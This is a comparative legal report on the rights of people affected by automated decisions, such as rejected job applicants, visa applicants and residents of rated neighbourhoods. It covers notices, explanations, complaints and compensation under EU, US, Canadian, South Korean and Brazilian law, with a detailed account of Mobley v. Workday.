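California gives people a right to opt out of automated decisions, but exceptions remove most of that right for D. A business need not let people opt out if it lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An employer also need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. D could still correct personal information. A borrower is better off if the rules cover the lender, because the lender must then offer either an opt-out or an appeal.

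In New York City, employers must state in the notice that candidates can request an alternative selection process, but the city's rules do not require employers to provide one. The request may be more useful to disabled applicants, because other laws entitle them to reasonable accommodation.

Canada's directive creates no appeal of its own, but the woman in Dakar normally has 60 days to ask the Federal Court for permission to challenge a refusal. If she wins, a different officer usually reconsiders her application.

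South Korea's AI Basic Act gives D no way to contest a decision. Since March 2024, however, the country's Personal Information Protection Act has let people request an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights. In some cases they can also refuse the decision and have a person reconsider it.

The EU's platform work directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law, is a better model for contesting decisions. A courier can demand an explanation of a decision that an automated system took or supported, and can ask the platform to review it. The platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it within another two weeks or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

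A review helps D less than it helps the courier, because the courier's account still exists, while C will probably have filled the vacancy. None of the general laws requires an employer to keep a job open during a review. Notice before the decision is therefore especially useful in hiring, because D can supply missing information or check the dates on the CV while doing so can still affect the result.

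The table shows what D can demand, assuming that the software rejected D without human involvement, that C falls within the law in question, and that C's duties under it have started. For Canada, C is a federal department.

| Law | Notice of the software | Explanation | Chance to change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, but at no fixed time | On request, from C | None |
| GDPR | When C collects the CV | On request, including how C used D's data | Human review and correction of data |
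| UK | Information about the decision | On request | Human review and correction of data |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | None for D | No binding right | None |
| South Korea, Personal Information Protection Act | Published criteria for automated decisions | On request | Refusal and human reconsideration in some cases |
| Colorado | General notice | Automatic, within 30 days of the rejection | Human review and correction of data |
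| California | At or before collection of D's data | On request, normally within 45 days | Correction of data; usually no opt-out or appeal in hiring |
| Canada | From Level II | General at Level I, on request at Level II, automatic at Levels III and IV | Existing appeals and court review |
| New York City | Ten business days before use, for residents | None for the individual result | A request for another process, which C may refuse |

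## Complaints, lawsuits and compensation

If C ignores D's request for an explanation, D can complain to a regulator, sue C or claim compensation, as long as the law allows D to do so. The people who may take each of these steps often differ, even under a single law.

### Complaints under the EU AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets "any natural or legal person" complain to a market surveillance authority, a national body that enforces the act. The person only needs grounds to believe that someone has broken the rules. The law firm Steptoe concludes in *EU AI Act Decoded*, a briefing on Mondaq, that complainants probably don't need a particular interest in the case or proof of damage.

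The group that can complain under Article 85 is much wider than affected persons. It includes A's competitors, trade unions and journalists. It also clearly includes companies, whose right to an explanation under Article 86 is disputed. Article 85 has no location condition, so the candidate in Toronto and the visa applicant in Dakar can complain without showing that they are "located in the Union".

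But a complaint under Article 85 may achieve little. The authority must take it into account in its work, but the article sets no deadline for a reply and does not require a ruling on D's case. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must tell data subjects within three months how their complaint is progressing, and they can take the authority to court if it does not. OQ's case reached the Court of Justice because OQ could challenge the authority in Hesse.

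If a market surveillance authority acts on a complaint, it can inspect a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Under Articles 79 and 82, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, it can also order a company to correct or withdraw a system, and act against a system that meets every rule but still threatens fundamental rights. Such an order could stop A's software from marking down graduates of D's college. It would not reopen D's rejection, and confidentiality rules in Article 78 could prevent D from learning what the inspectors found.

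D cannot complain yet that C broke the high-risk rules, because those rules do not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. D could complain now about a prohibited practice, for example if C used software to read D's emotions in a video interview. The act bans this in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace.

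It may be hard to find out where to send a complaint. Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. In April 2026 the Commission's list gave a contact point for only eight of the 27 countries, and three of those eight appointments were provisional. Other countries may have named one since.

C's own staff can also report a breach, and Article 87 of the AI Act protects them from retaliation by applying the EU's whistleblower directive. The directive also covers job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment, so D would have some protection if C, for instance, blacklisted D for reporting it.

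An authority can fine a deployer up to 15 million euros, or 3% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher, for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. D would receive none of the money. This fine does not apply to breaches of Article 86, so the penalty for refusing D an explanation depends on national law.

### Compensation under EU law

The AI Act gives nobody a right to damages. The legislators reasoned that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people harmed by AI (European Commission, *Recital 170*). How effective those remedies are depends on the kind of harm.

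Under Article 82 of the GDPR, "any person" who suffers damage because an organisation broke the regulation can claim compensation. This wording is wider than "data subject", and the recital on compensation also refers to damage that "a person" may suffer. But the recital mentions only data subjects when it promises full and effective compensation, so it is unclear whether D's partner could claim for losses that followed from D's rejection. The Court of Justice has held that claimants must show that the breach caused them damage, though the damage need not be serious.

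In September 2025, the Court ruled on a claim by a job applicant to Quirin Privatbank, a German bank. While he was negotiating his salary, an employee sent a message about the negotiation to somebody else. The Court held that feelings such as fear or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves them and shows that the breach caused them. D could make a similar claim if C unlawfully left the rejection to software or ignored a request for D's data. The award would probably be small. To recover lost wages, D would have to show that C would otherwise have offered D the job, which is seldom possible for one applicant among 300.

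Few people will sue over a small sum, so it matters who can sue on their behalf. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a data subject authorise a nonprofit organisation to complain and go to court for them, and to claim compensation where national law allows it. Member states may also let such organisations complain and go to court without anyone's authorisation, but not claim compensation.

Article 110 of the AI Act creates another kind of group action. It adds the act to the laws that approved organisations, mainly consumer associations, can enforce in court under the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions. These organisations can ask a court to stop a breach or to order redress for a group of consumers. The directive does not itself create a right to compensation, so an organisation seeking money for its group must rely on another law that does.

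Under the directive, D also faces the same difficulty as in Texas. The directive protects consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. Someone borrowing to buy a car is a consumer, and so is someone who asks a chatbot about a divorce. C could argue that D applied for the job in a professional capacity. In a 2022 case about which country's courts could hear a claim, the Court of Justice held that an employee was not a consumer when he made an agreement connected with his job. If courts apply the same reasoning to job applicants, Article 110 will help rejected borrowers more than rejected job applicants.

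### Who can claim for a defective product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Any individual who suffers certain kinds of damage can claim compensation, whether or not they bought or used the product. If a diagnostic tool misses a tumour because of a defect, the patient can claim against its manufacturer without having to prove negligence.

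Software defects can be difficult to prove, but the directive helps claimants. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume one if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A breach of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems could therefore help the patient win, although the act itself provides no compensation.

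D has no claim under the directive. It compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but losing a job opportunity is a purely economic loss. It also excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even if the data is also used privately. According to a recital, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves lead to liability. Even if D's loss were covered, C would not be liable unless it had substantially modified the software, because the directive mainly applies to manufacturers and importers.

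### The liability directive that the EU abandoned

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered D. It gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of what the directive would address. Claimants would still have had to prove that the company was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the system's harmful output.

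In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Several governments were unenthusiastic, and business groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough, and that a third law would add cost and uncertainty before anyone knew how the first two worked. Consumer organisations argued that people harmed by opaque software can rarely prove what went wrong. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that companies and claimants would face different liability rules in each of the 27 member states.

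The case for withdrawal is strongest for physical injuries, which the Product Liability Directive already covers, and weak for rejected applicants, whose losses that directive excludes. The withdrawal is also hard to reconcile with Recital 170 of the AI Act, which states that existing remedies were effective. When legislators adopted the Act in 2024, the Commission was still asking them to pass the directive it later withdrew, on the grounds that national liability rules were not good enough for AI.

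But D would have gained less from the abandoned directive than its supporters sometimes suggested. EU discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. Those facts are difficult to get. In 2012 the Court of Justice considered the case of Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer whom a German company had rejected twice without an interview. It held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired somebody else, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to tell her anything as evidence against it. D could use this argument if C refused to discuss the score.

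### Who enforces the US state rules

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's new act, so D cannot sue under it. Lowenstein Sandler explains that if a company can correct a breach, the attorney general must give it 60 days to do so before taking action, unless the breach was knowing or repeated. An employer that never told D about the software's role could therefore avoid a penalty by sending the information months late. D can still sue for discrimination under other laws. Under the act, courts should then divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to their fault.

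California's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the state's rules on automated decisions. Individuals can sue under the privacy act only over certain data breaches, but the agency can investigate a sworn complaint from "any person". A job applicant in Reno, who is not a consumer under the act, may therefore report a San Francisco employer for failing to notify applicants in Oakland.

Individuals can enforce Illinois's AI rules for employers, which are part of the state's Human Rights Act. Someone who believes an employer has broken the rules has two years to file a charge with the Illinois Department of Human Rights, and can later sue the employer for damages, including lost pay. Failing to give notice of AI use is itself a civil rights violation, so an employee can bring a claim without proving discrimination, though the damages for a missing notice alone might be low.

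Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers have not been able to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

### Mobley v. Workday: suing the vendor

The leading American case on hiring software relies on decades-old federal discrimination laws. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. In his complaint, he says he has sent more than 100 applications since 2017 to employers that used a platform made by Workday, a personnel software company, and that all of them rejected him. One was Hewlett Packard Enterprise, where he was already working on contract in a similar role. Another, Unum, rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

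In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday, not the employers. In the hiring example, this is like D suing A. This was sensible because any one of the employers might have had an ordinary reason for turning him down. If the software caused the rejections, the evidence would be the pattern across many employers, and Workday hosts the applications.

Federal discrimination laws bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday was not hiring for these jobs itself. The court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, the law firm Proskauer reports. He tried again, also arguing that Workday was an indirect employer or an agent of the employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported him. It argued that a software vendor becomes an agent if employers give it significant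 authority, for example by relying on the results of a selection procedure it runs for them, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the agent theory in July 2024, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She started from the laws on race, age and disability discrimination, which define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Rejecting candidates is traditionally an employer's job, so a company that takes over this job can be liable itself. Lin found nothing in the laws to suggest that this changes when software does the rejecting.

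She also put a hypothetical case to Workday, in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and the employers using it do not know. The employers would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor were not liable as an agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Under Lin's reasoning, a vendor whose software only applies criteria that the employer chose, as a spreadsheet might, is not an agent. Company B would probably not be an agent either, because C did not hand over any part of its hiring to B. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Lin also rejected the claims that Workday itself meant to discriminate. The case continues on the theory of disparate impact, which covers practices that look neutral but put a protected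 group at a disadvantage.

### Who belongs to Mobley's group

Four more plaintiffs over 40 joined Mobley, and in May 2025 Lin let them invite others to join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines the group as people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Three conditions decide whether that happened:

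- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

An applicant is outside the group if the employer had switched off the AI features, even if Workday's platform handled the application. The definition also leaves unclear whether middle ratings count as a recommendation. One Workday tool rates the match between a candidate's skills and a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and Lin told the parties to work out which of these ratings count.

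Workday objected that many members of the group were not qualified for the jobs they applied for. Lin replied that applicants who want a court to stop the practice need only show that they had to compete on unequal terms and intend to apply through Workday again, which even an unqualified applicant can do. But an applicant who would not have got the job anyway may have no losses to claim as damages. Lin suggested that a trial could first decide whether Workday was liable and then consider each person's losses.

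Workday estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, and that the invitation to join could reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that this was no reason to withhold it, since a company does not escape a claim because it allegedly harmed many people. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to opt in, according to Wiggins Childs (2026), one of the plaintiffs' law firms, and about 15,000 did.

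### Rulings in 2026 and the next hearing

On 6 March 2026, Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, finds this unsurprising because courts had allowed such claims for years. Lin also dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because the complaint did not explain how software could have detected either condition.

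The plaintiffs rewrote their complaint, and on 22 June Lin let more of it proceed. She accepted that software might screen out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in their employment history. She also held that people outside California can sue under the state's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). An applicant in Reno could therefore use that law against a Californian vendor, although California's privacy rules do not protect her.

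The plaintiffs have had setbacks too. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin said in January that their lawyers seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel". On 1 June a ruling let Workday withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege, so the plaintiffs must prove bias without it.

In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. People must opt in to a collective action like the age claim, whereas a certified class normally includes everyone who fits its definition. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argued that employers made the decisions, that each employer configures the features for itself, and that there is no evidence the AI scored most of the 15,000 people who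 joined.

Workday also says in its filing that 112 of the employers that rejected the plaintiffs had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. This may mean that the software made no difference, but the comparison uses applicants' own accounts rather than rejection rates, and the data that the plaintiffs received does not include anyone's age.

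Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group bringing the age claim, each member will have to pursue it alone, which few could afford. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates against anyone.

### Judicial review in Canada

In Canada, "anyone directly affected" by a federal decision can seek judicial review. This group overlaps with the directive's clients, but the two are not identical. When the woman in Dakar is refused a visitor visa, she belongs to both groups, while her brother in Montreal probably belongs to neither.

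The court asks whether the decision was fair and reasonable. It does not award damages on review, so the woman who missed her father's funeral would need a separate claim against the government, which would be hard to win.

The directive helps mainly with evidence. A notice can alert her to the software, and the published impact assessment describes what the system is supposed to do. If the department ignored the directive, she could cite the breach as a sign of unfairness, but it would not be enough on its own to overturn the refusal. In a 2023 case, an applicant called Haghshenas argued that immigration software had decided his work permit application. The court rejected the argument because the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision. An applicant who blames the software therefore needs to show how it influenced the officer.

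### Fines and individual claims in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act gives neither users nor affected persons a claim for damages. Anyone can report a suspected breach to the ministry, which may then investigate. Once the ministry starts to impose fines, the maximum of 30 million won will be small for a large company, and none of it will go to the person harmed. D's report would probably fail anyway, because C is not an "AI business operator" under the guidelines.

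D has better prospects under other Korean laws. The Personal Information Protection Act lets people claim damages from an organisation that breaches it, and the organisation must prove it was not at fault. A mediation committee can settle smaller disputes. The National Human Rights Commission hears complaints about discrimination in hiring, including by private employers, but it can only make recommendations. South Korea has separate laws against discrimination by age, sex and disability but no general one, so what D can claim depends on the reason for the low score.

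The table shows how the classes differ. It leaves out claims that people can bring under other laws.

| Law | Who may complain | Who may go to court | Who may receive compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any person or company | Approved organisations, for consumers | Nobody under the act itself |
| GDPR | Data subjects | Data subjects, or nonprofits acting for them | "Any person" who suffers damage |
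| EU Product Liability Directive | No complaints procedure | Human beings whom a defective product harms | The same people, for listed kinds of damage |
| Colorado's AI act | Anyone can alert the attorney general | Only the attorney general | Nobody by right |
| California's automated-decision rules | Any person, under oath | The privacy agency and the attorney general | Nobody by right |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | People who allege a violation of their rights | The same people, after filing a charge | The same people, if they prove loss |
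| Canada's directive | No formal procedure | Anyone directly affected, through judicial review | Nobody through judicial review |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Anyone can report a breach | Nobody | Nobody |

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on AI, an international treaty, deals with remedies for people affected by AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Its signatories include Canada, Japan, the UK, the US and the EU.

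Article 14 requires countries to provide "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations that result from AI systems. They must ensure that affected persons can get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or "substantially informed", and can complain to a competent authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights. Like the EU AI Act, the convention uses the term "affected persons" without defining it.

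The convention binds governments, so D could not sue C under it. It applies fully to public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each country choose how to address risks from other private companies. An applicant to a city council would therefore have a stronger argument than an applicant to a shop.

The convention takes effect after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, ratify it. It had not taken effect by the end of 2025, though later ratifications may have changed that. Park notes that Switzerland, for example, planned to have only a draft of its implementing law by the end of 2026.

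### Whether general law protects people better

Some lawyers doubt that affected people need laws written for AI. Park argues that the harms AI causes are often inseparable from older harms in each field, so a general AI law tends to duplicate existing rules and regulate too much. India's government takes a similar view in its November 2025 guidelines, which rely on existing laws for now.

Mobley's case supports this view. The federal laws protect individuals from discrimination whatever tool an employer uses, so he did not need to be a "consumer" or "user", and nobody had to decide whether Workday's product was high-risk. Lin could apply the laws to software without waiting for legislators. A successful claim can also lead to compensation, which the AI laws of the EU, Colorado and South Korea do not give individuals.

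But general law helps only people who know they have a claim. Claims Journal reports few lawsuits over hiring software, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing that employers use it. Mobley had to guess from the hour of a rejection that software was involved. Notices under AI laws would give others better evidence. Documentation duties like those in the EU AI Act would too, because a regulator could inspect a provider's test results even if the provider fought to keep them out of a lawsuit.

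General protection can also weaken without any change to the law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The EEOC, which had supported Mobley the year before, is therefore unlikely to take on a similar case for D. Private lawsuits remain possible, but they need lawyers willing to work for years before anyone pays them.

The larger limit is that discrimination law covers only certain reasons for a rejection. If A's software marks D down for being 55, discrimination law is D's best route, and an AI law is useful mainly for the evidence it provides. If the software misread the dates on D's CV, there is probably no discrimination, and the right to correct data or ask for a human review is more useful. If the software marked D down because graduates of D's college tended to leave their jobs early, D may have a claim if most of the college's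 students are Black, like that of Mobley, whose CV lists Morehouse, a historically Black college. If the college's students are similar to those at other colleges, the software can count the college against D without breaking discrimination law.

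## People and groups the definitions leave out

D at least applied for something, received a rejection and knows which company sent it. Some people never learn that an AI system affected them. Others know what happened but have no decision to challenge, or nobody to complain about.

### Five hard cases

The table shows what each person has and lacks. The bystander takes up two rows, because a scan and a collision raise different problems.

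| Person | Decision about them? | Their personal data? | Likely to know? | Serious effect on them alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander whom a camera scans | No | Yes, briefly | Only from a sign | No |
| Bystander whom a robot hits | No | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| Child whose parent loses a benefit | No, only about the parent | Usually | Perhaps | Yes |
| Person who never sees an advert | Arguably | Yes | No | Rarely |
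| Resident of a "high-risk" neighbourhood | No, only about the area | Not in the rating | Rarely | Usually small |
| Person in a synthetic video | No | Yes | Often, but late | Yes |

A supermarket in Lyon compares customers' faces with photographs of suspected shoplifters. The AI Act, as quoted by Osborne Clarke, calls this remote biometric identification, which recognises people "without their active involvement". When a customer who is not on the list walks in, the software finds no match and deletes her image. She was briefly a data subject under the GDPR, which restricts biometric identification so tightly that the supermarket probably broke the law. But nobody decided anything about her, so Article 86 of the AI Act gives her no right to an explanation, and she may never find out that she was scanned. In a similar case in 2018, Germany's Constitutional Court held that police number-plate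 checks interfere with the rights of every driver they scan, even if the plate matches nothing. The customer's position is weaker than the drivers', because constitutional rights mainly restrict the state.

A delivery robot that hits a pedestrian may have recorded him only as an obstacle two metres ahead. He has no decision to challenge and perhaps no data to request. He also needs the rights to do so less than others the definitions leave out, because negligence and product liability law has long protected bystanders who are physically injured.

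The definitions leave out children who are harmed by a decision about a parent. If a welfare office's software flags a mother's claim as suspicious and the office stops her payments, she can ask for reasons and appeal. Her six-year-old son goes without the same money but has no claim of his own. The office's file probably contains his name and age, but both are correct, so his rights as a data subject don't help him. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used software to select childcare benefit claims for checking and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The state later had to create a special scheme to pay their children, who received between 2,000 and 10,000 euros each, depending on age.

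A person who is never shown an advert goes unprotected mainly because she doesn't know she missed it. Software on an online platform learns which people tend to click on an advert for a flat and shows it to others like them, and nobody notifies the rest. In 2019 US researchers bought job adverts on Facebook and chose the same target audience for each. Adverts for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% women, while adverts for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. No individual user could have noticed this. The AI Act lists software that places targeted job adverts as high-risk, but has no equivalent entry for housing. Colorado exempts advertising, and California does not count it as a significant decision. Even in the EU, someone who learned she had missed a job advert would have to show that missing that one vacancy affected her significantly.

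The police forecast in the earlier example harmed a teenager whom officers kept stopping. The same rating may harm his neighbours even if they never meet an officer. Extra patrols record more minor offences, which can push the rating up again, and shops or insurers may avoid the area. The rating describes a place, so it contains no personal data and is not a decision about any resident. The Commission's guidelines treat most forecasts about places as outside the act's ban on predicting individual crime, and the policing entries in Annex III do not clearly cover them either.

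Finally, a deepfake might show a teacher insulting her pupils' religion. She is identifiable, so the video is her personal data, and the harm is severe. But nobody assessed her or made a decision about her, and she may have no defendant under the AI Act. If a pupil made the video at home for fun, the Act's exclusion for personal use exempts him even from the duty to label deepfakes, though a label would mainly help viewers. The GDPR has a similar exclusion, which ends once he publishes the video to the world. The EU's new ban on fake intimate images does not cover this video.

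### Harm that nobody can claim alone

Group harm is damage spread so thinly or indirectly that no single member of the group has a strong claim. Suppose advertising software shows well-paid jobs mostly to men, which costs 100,000 women an average of 30 euros each a year, or 3 million euros in total. A lawsuit over 30 euros isn't worth its cost, and no woman can prove that she would have got one of the jobs.

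Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, argues that the law should treat some of this damage as harm to society. Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes three kinds. If police use a facial recognition system that misidentifies people of colour, each person it misidentifies suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of those individual harms. Societal harm falls on everyone, whatever their colour and whether or not a camera ever scans them, because everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. The argument then runs as follows:

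1. AI can damage interests that belong to society as a whole, such as equality, fair elections and the rule of law.
2. EU law relies mainly on individuals to challenge harmful practices, and they usually have to show an infringement of their own rights or some harm to themselves.
3. Individuals often don't act. They may not know about the harm (the "knowledge gap problem") or may find it too small to be worth the cost (the "threshold problem"). They may also have consented in return for some benefit, which makes it harder for others to object (the "egocentrism problem").
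4. A system that relies on individuals will therefore leave much societal harm unchallenged.
5. Environmental law faced the same difficulty and adopted remedies that do not require an injured individual.

Smuha concludes that AI law should borrow remedies from environmental law. Before buying an AI system, a public authority would publish an impact assessment that anyone could comment on. An agency would collect independent information about AI's effects, as the European Environment Agency does for pollution. Members of the public could obtain information and challenge public decisions without showing that they had suffered harm.

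The argument holds even if a sceptic rejects the first premise and treats society's interest in equality as only the sum of individual interests, because the second and third premises are enough to explain why nobody sues over 30 euros. The environmental analogy is easier to challenge, since inspectors can measure an oil spill but not damage to the rule of law. Smuha acknowledges this and suggests measuring the components of the rule of law, as existing indexes do. People also disagree about what harms democracy, so a general right to sue over societal harm would leave judges to settle political disputes. Smuha's procedural rights mostly avoid that problem, since a court would only have to check whether the authority had assessed the system and consulted people.

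*AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022), a post that draws on Smuha's work, traces the gap to a Western habit of picturing harm as one action that injures one person at one moment. A neighbourhood's rating does not fit that picture because it causes harm over years. In *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), Heidi Lund adds that EU rules miss the cumulative effects of AI systems that are individually lawful. If so, enforcing the existing rules perfectly would not help.

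### Group privacy

Writers on group privacy, including Brent Mittelstadt, Linnet Taylor and Luciano Floridi, reach a related conclusion from the way profiling works. Software that predicts behaviour sorts people into categories and treats the members of each category alike. D's low score came from belonging to the category "graduates of this college". Many categories have no name, and their members do not know they belong to them. Data protection law protects identifiable people, so a company can strip the names from its records, learn how a category behaves and apply the lesson to a stranger. Smuha cites the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen's point that one person's data can be used against another who never supplied any. Floridi compares most people to sardines. A fishing boat tries to catch the whole shoal, so saving one sardine may require protecting the shoal. The group privacy writers infer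 that the law should protect groups as well as identifiable individuals.

The strong version of this view gives the right to the group itself. But somebody has to decide when to use the right, and the people in a category such as "people who shop at night on old phones" have no way to decide together. A public body or association would have to act for them without knowing what they want. Members' interests may also conflict, since some residents of the high-risk neighbourhood would like fewer patrols and others would like more.

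A weaker version keeps the rights with individuals but lets them object to unfair inferences about the categories software puts them in. This would be enough for D, who does not need to speak for the college's other graduates. It would not help the residents much, because none of them can show what the rating did to them personally.

### Naming the groups in advance

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to a March 2026 technical note by Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, the deployer must describe how, when and how often it will use the system, how people will oversee it and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must also identify the categories of people and "groups likely to be affected", and the specific risks to them.

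Taking the word "affected" seriously would include people whom Article 86 leaves out. A welfare office would have to consider claimants' children, though it would not need their names and the children would not need to know about the software. The office could then, for example, require an official to check the file before software stops a family's payments.

The duty to carry out an assessment covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have this duty. Police forces do, but only for listed high-risk systems, so a forecast about places may not require an assessment.

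Deployers also decide which groups to name in the assessment. A recital encourages them to involve representatives of those groups, but Article 27 does not require it. Deployers must send the results to the market surveillance authority, and public authorities must register a summary. Smuha proposes publishing the whole assessment and inviting comments. Without that, an office that names only "benefit claimants" might hear no objection. Article 27 belongs to the delayed chapter on high-risk systems, so the assessment duty starts on 2 December 2027.

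### Brazil's bill

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would give rights to groups as well as individuals. The original text, in the translation listed under Brazil Federal Senate (2023), gave rights to "persons affected by artificial intelligence systems". The later version gives them to the "person or group affected", as a coalition of more than 50 civil society organisations shows in Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025). Its main provisions are:

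- Article 5 applies whatever the system's level of risk. It gives affected people and groups a right to know when they are interacting with AI, to privacy and data protection, and to the correction of unlawful bias, whether direct or indirect.
- Article 6 applies to high-risk systems. It gives a right to an explanation of a "decision, recommendation or prediction", a right to contest it and a right to human review.
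- Article 11 lets people defend these rights before the competent authority or in court, "individually or collectively".

The word "prediction" covers the neighbourhood's risk rating, even if nobody has made a decision about any resident. If the policing tool counted as high-risk, the residents could ask for an explanation as a group. Article 11 also helps answer who speaks for them, a question the European Parliament's deleted definition left open. Brazilian law already lets prosecutors and associations sue over "diffuse" interests, which belong to an indefinite number of people in the same situation, such as everyone who lives beside a polluted river.

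The bill's right to information covers interactions with AI, so it leaves out residents affected by a police forecast, who do not interact with the system. The stronger rights depend on the result of a preliminary assessment of a system's risk, which companies may choose not to make. CGI.br wants this assessment to be compulsory, with a simpler version for small companies.

CGI.br also finds that the bill does too little for people depicted in synthetic videos. The bill bans AI systems intended to produce sexual abuse material involving children, but has no equivalent ban to protect adults, although women make up more than 90% of the targets of sexual deepfakes. The committee proposes a ban that covers anyone who has not expressly consented. It also suggests that legislators consider adding other harmful deepfakes to the high-risk list, which might help the teacher.

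The bill is not law. The Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until the two houses could agree on a text (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July the vote had been delayed until after the autumn elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October deputies were still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

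Leitão (2026) wrote in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* on 23 November that the bill was stalled. According to the column, technology companies want to delay the vote as long as possible and, if they cannot stop it, to strip the bill of its substance and leave the difficult subjects to later regulation. A more right-wing Congress takes office in February 2027. Fleck and Martins (2026) report in *Will Brazil Approve Digital Markets Bill Before New Congress Takes Office?* that technology regulation is expected to be extremely hard to pass after that.

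A narrower bill, on the rights of AI consumers, is also moving through the Chamber. The science and technology committee approved it in June, and it includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)). If only that bill became law, the residents might have to argue that they were consumers of a police forecast to be covered.

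### The case for narrow definitions

Brazil's broad wording met resistance early. In January 2024 the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with corporate members, asked legislators to clarify who counted as "people affected by AI systems" (CIPL (2024)). In July 2024 Senator Amin objected in *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023* that the draft definition included people affected only indirectly, and even people who benefited or were left no worse off. Amin argued that this created great legal uncertainty and proposed covering only people or groups who "suffer serious harm as a direct result" of an AI system.

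Companies have good reasons to want a limit. C can email 300 applicants, but a platform cannot sensibly notify everyone who did not see an advert. A rejection may also affect the applicant's partner, children and landlord. If all of them could demand an explanation, C would face several requests for each vacancy, and answering them might reveal the applicant's private information.

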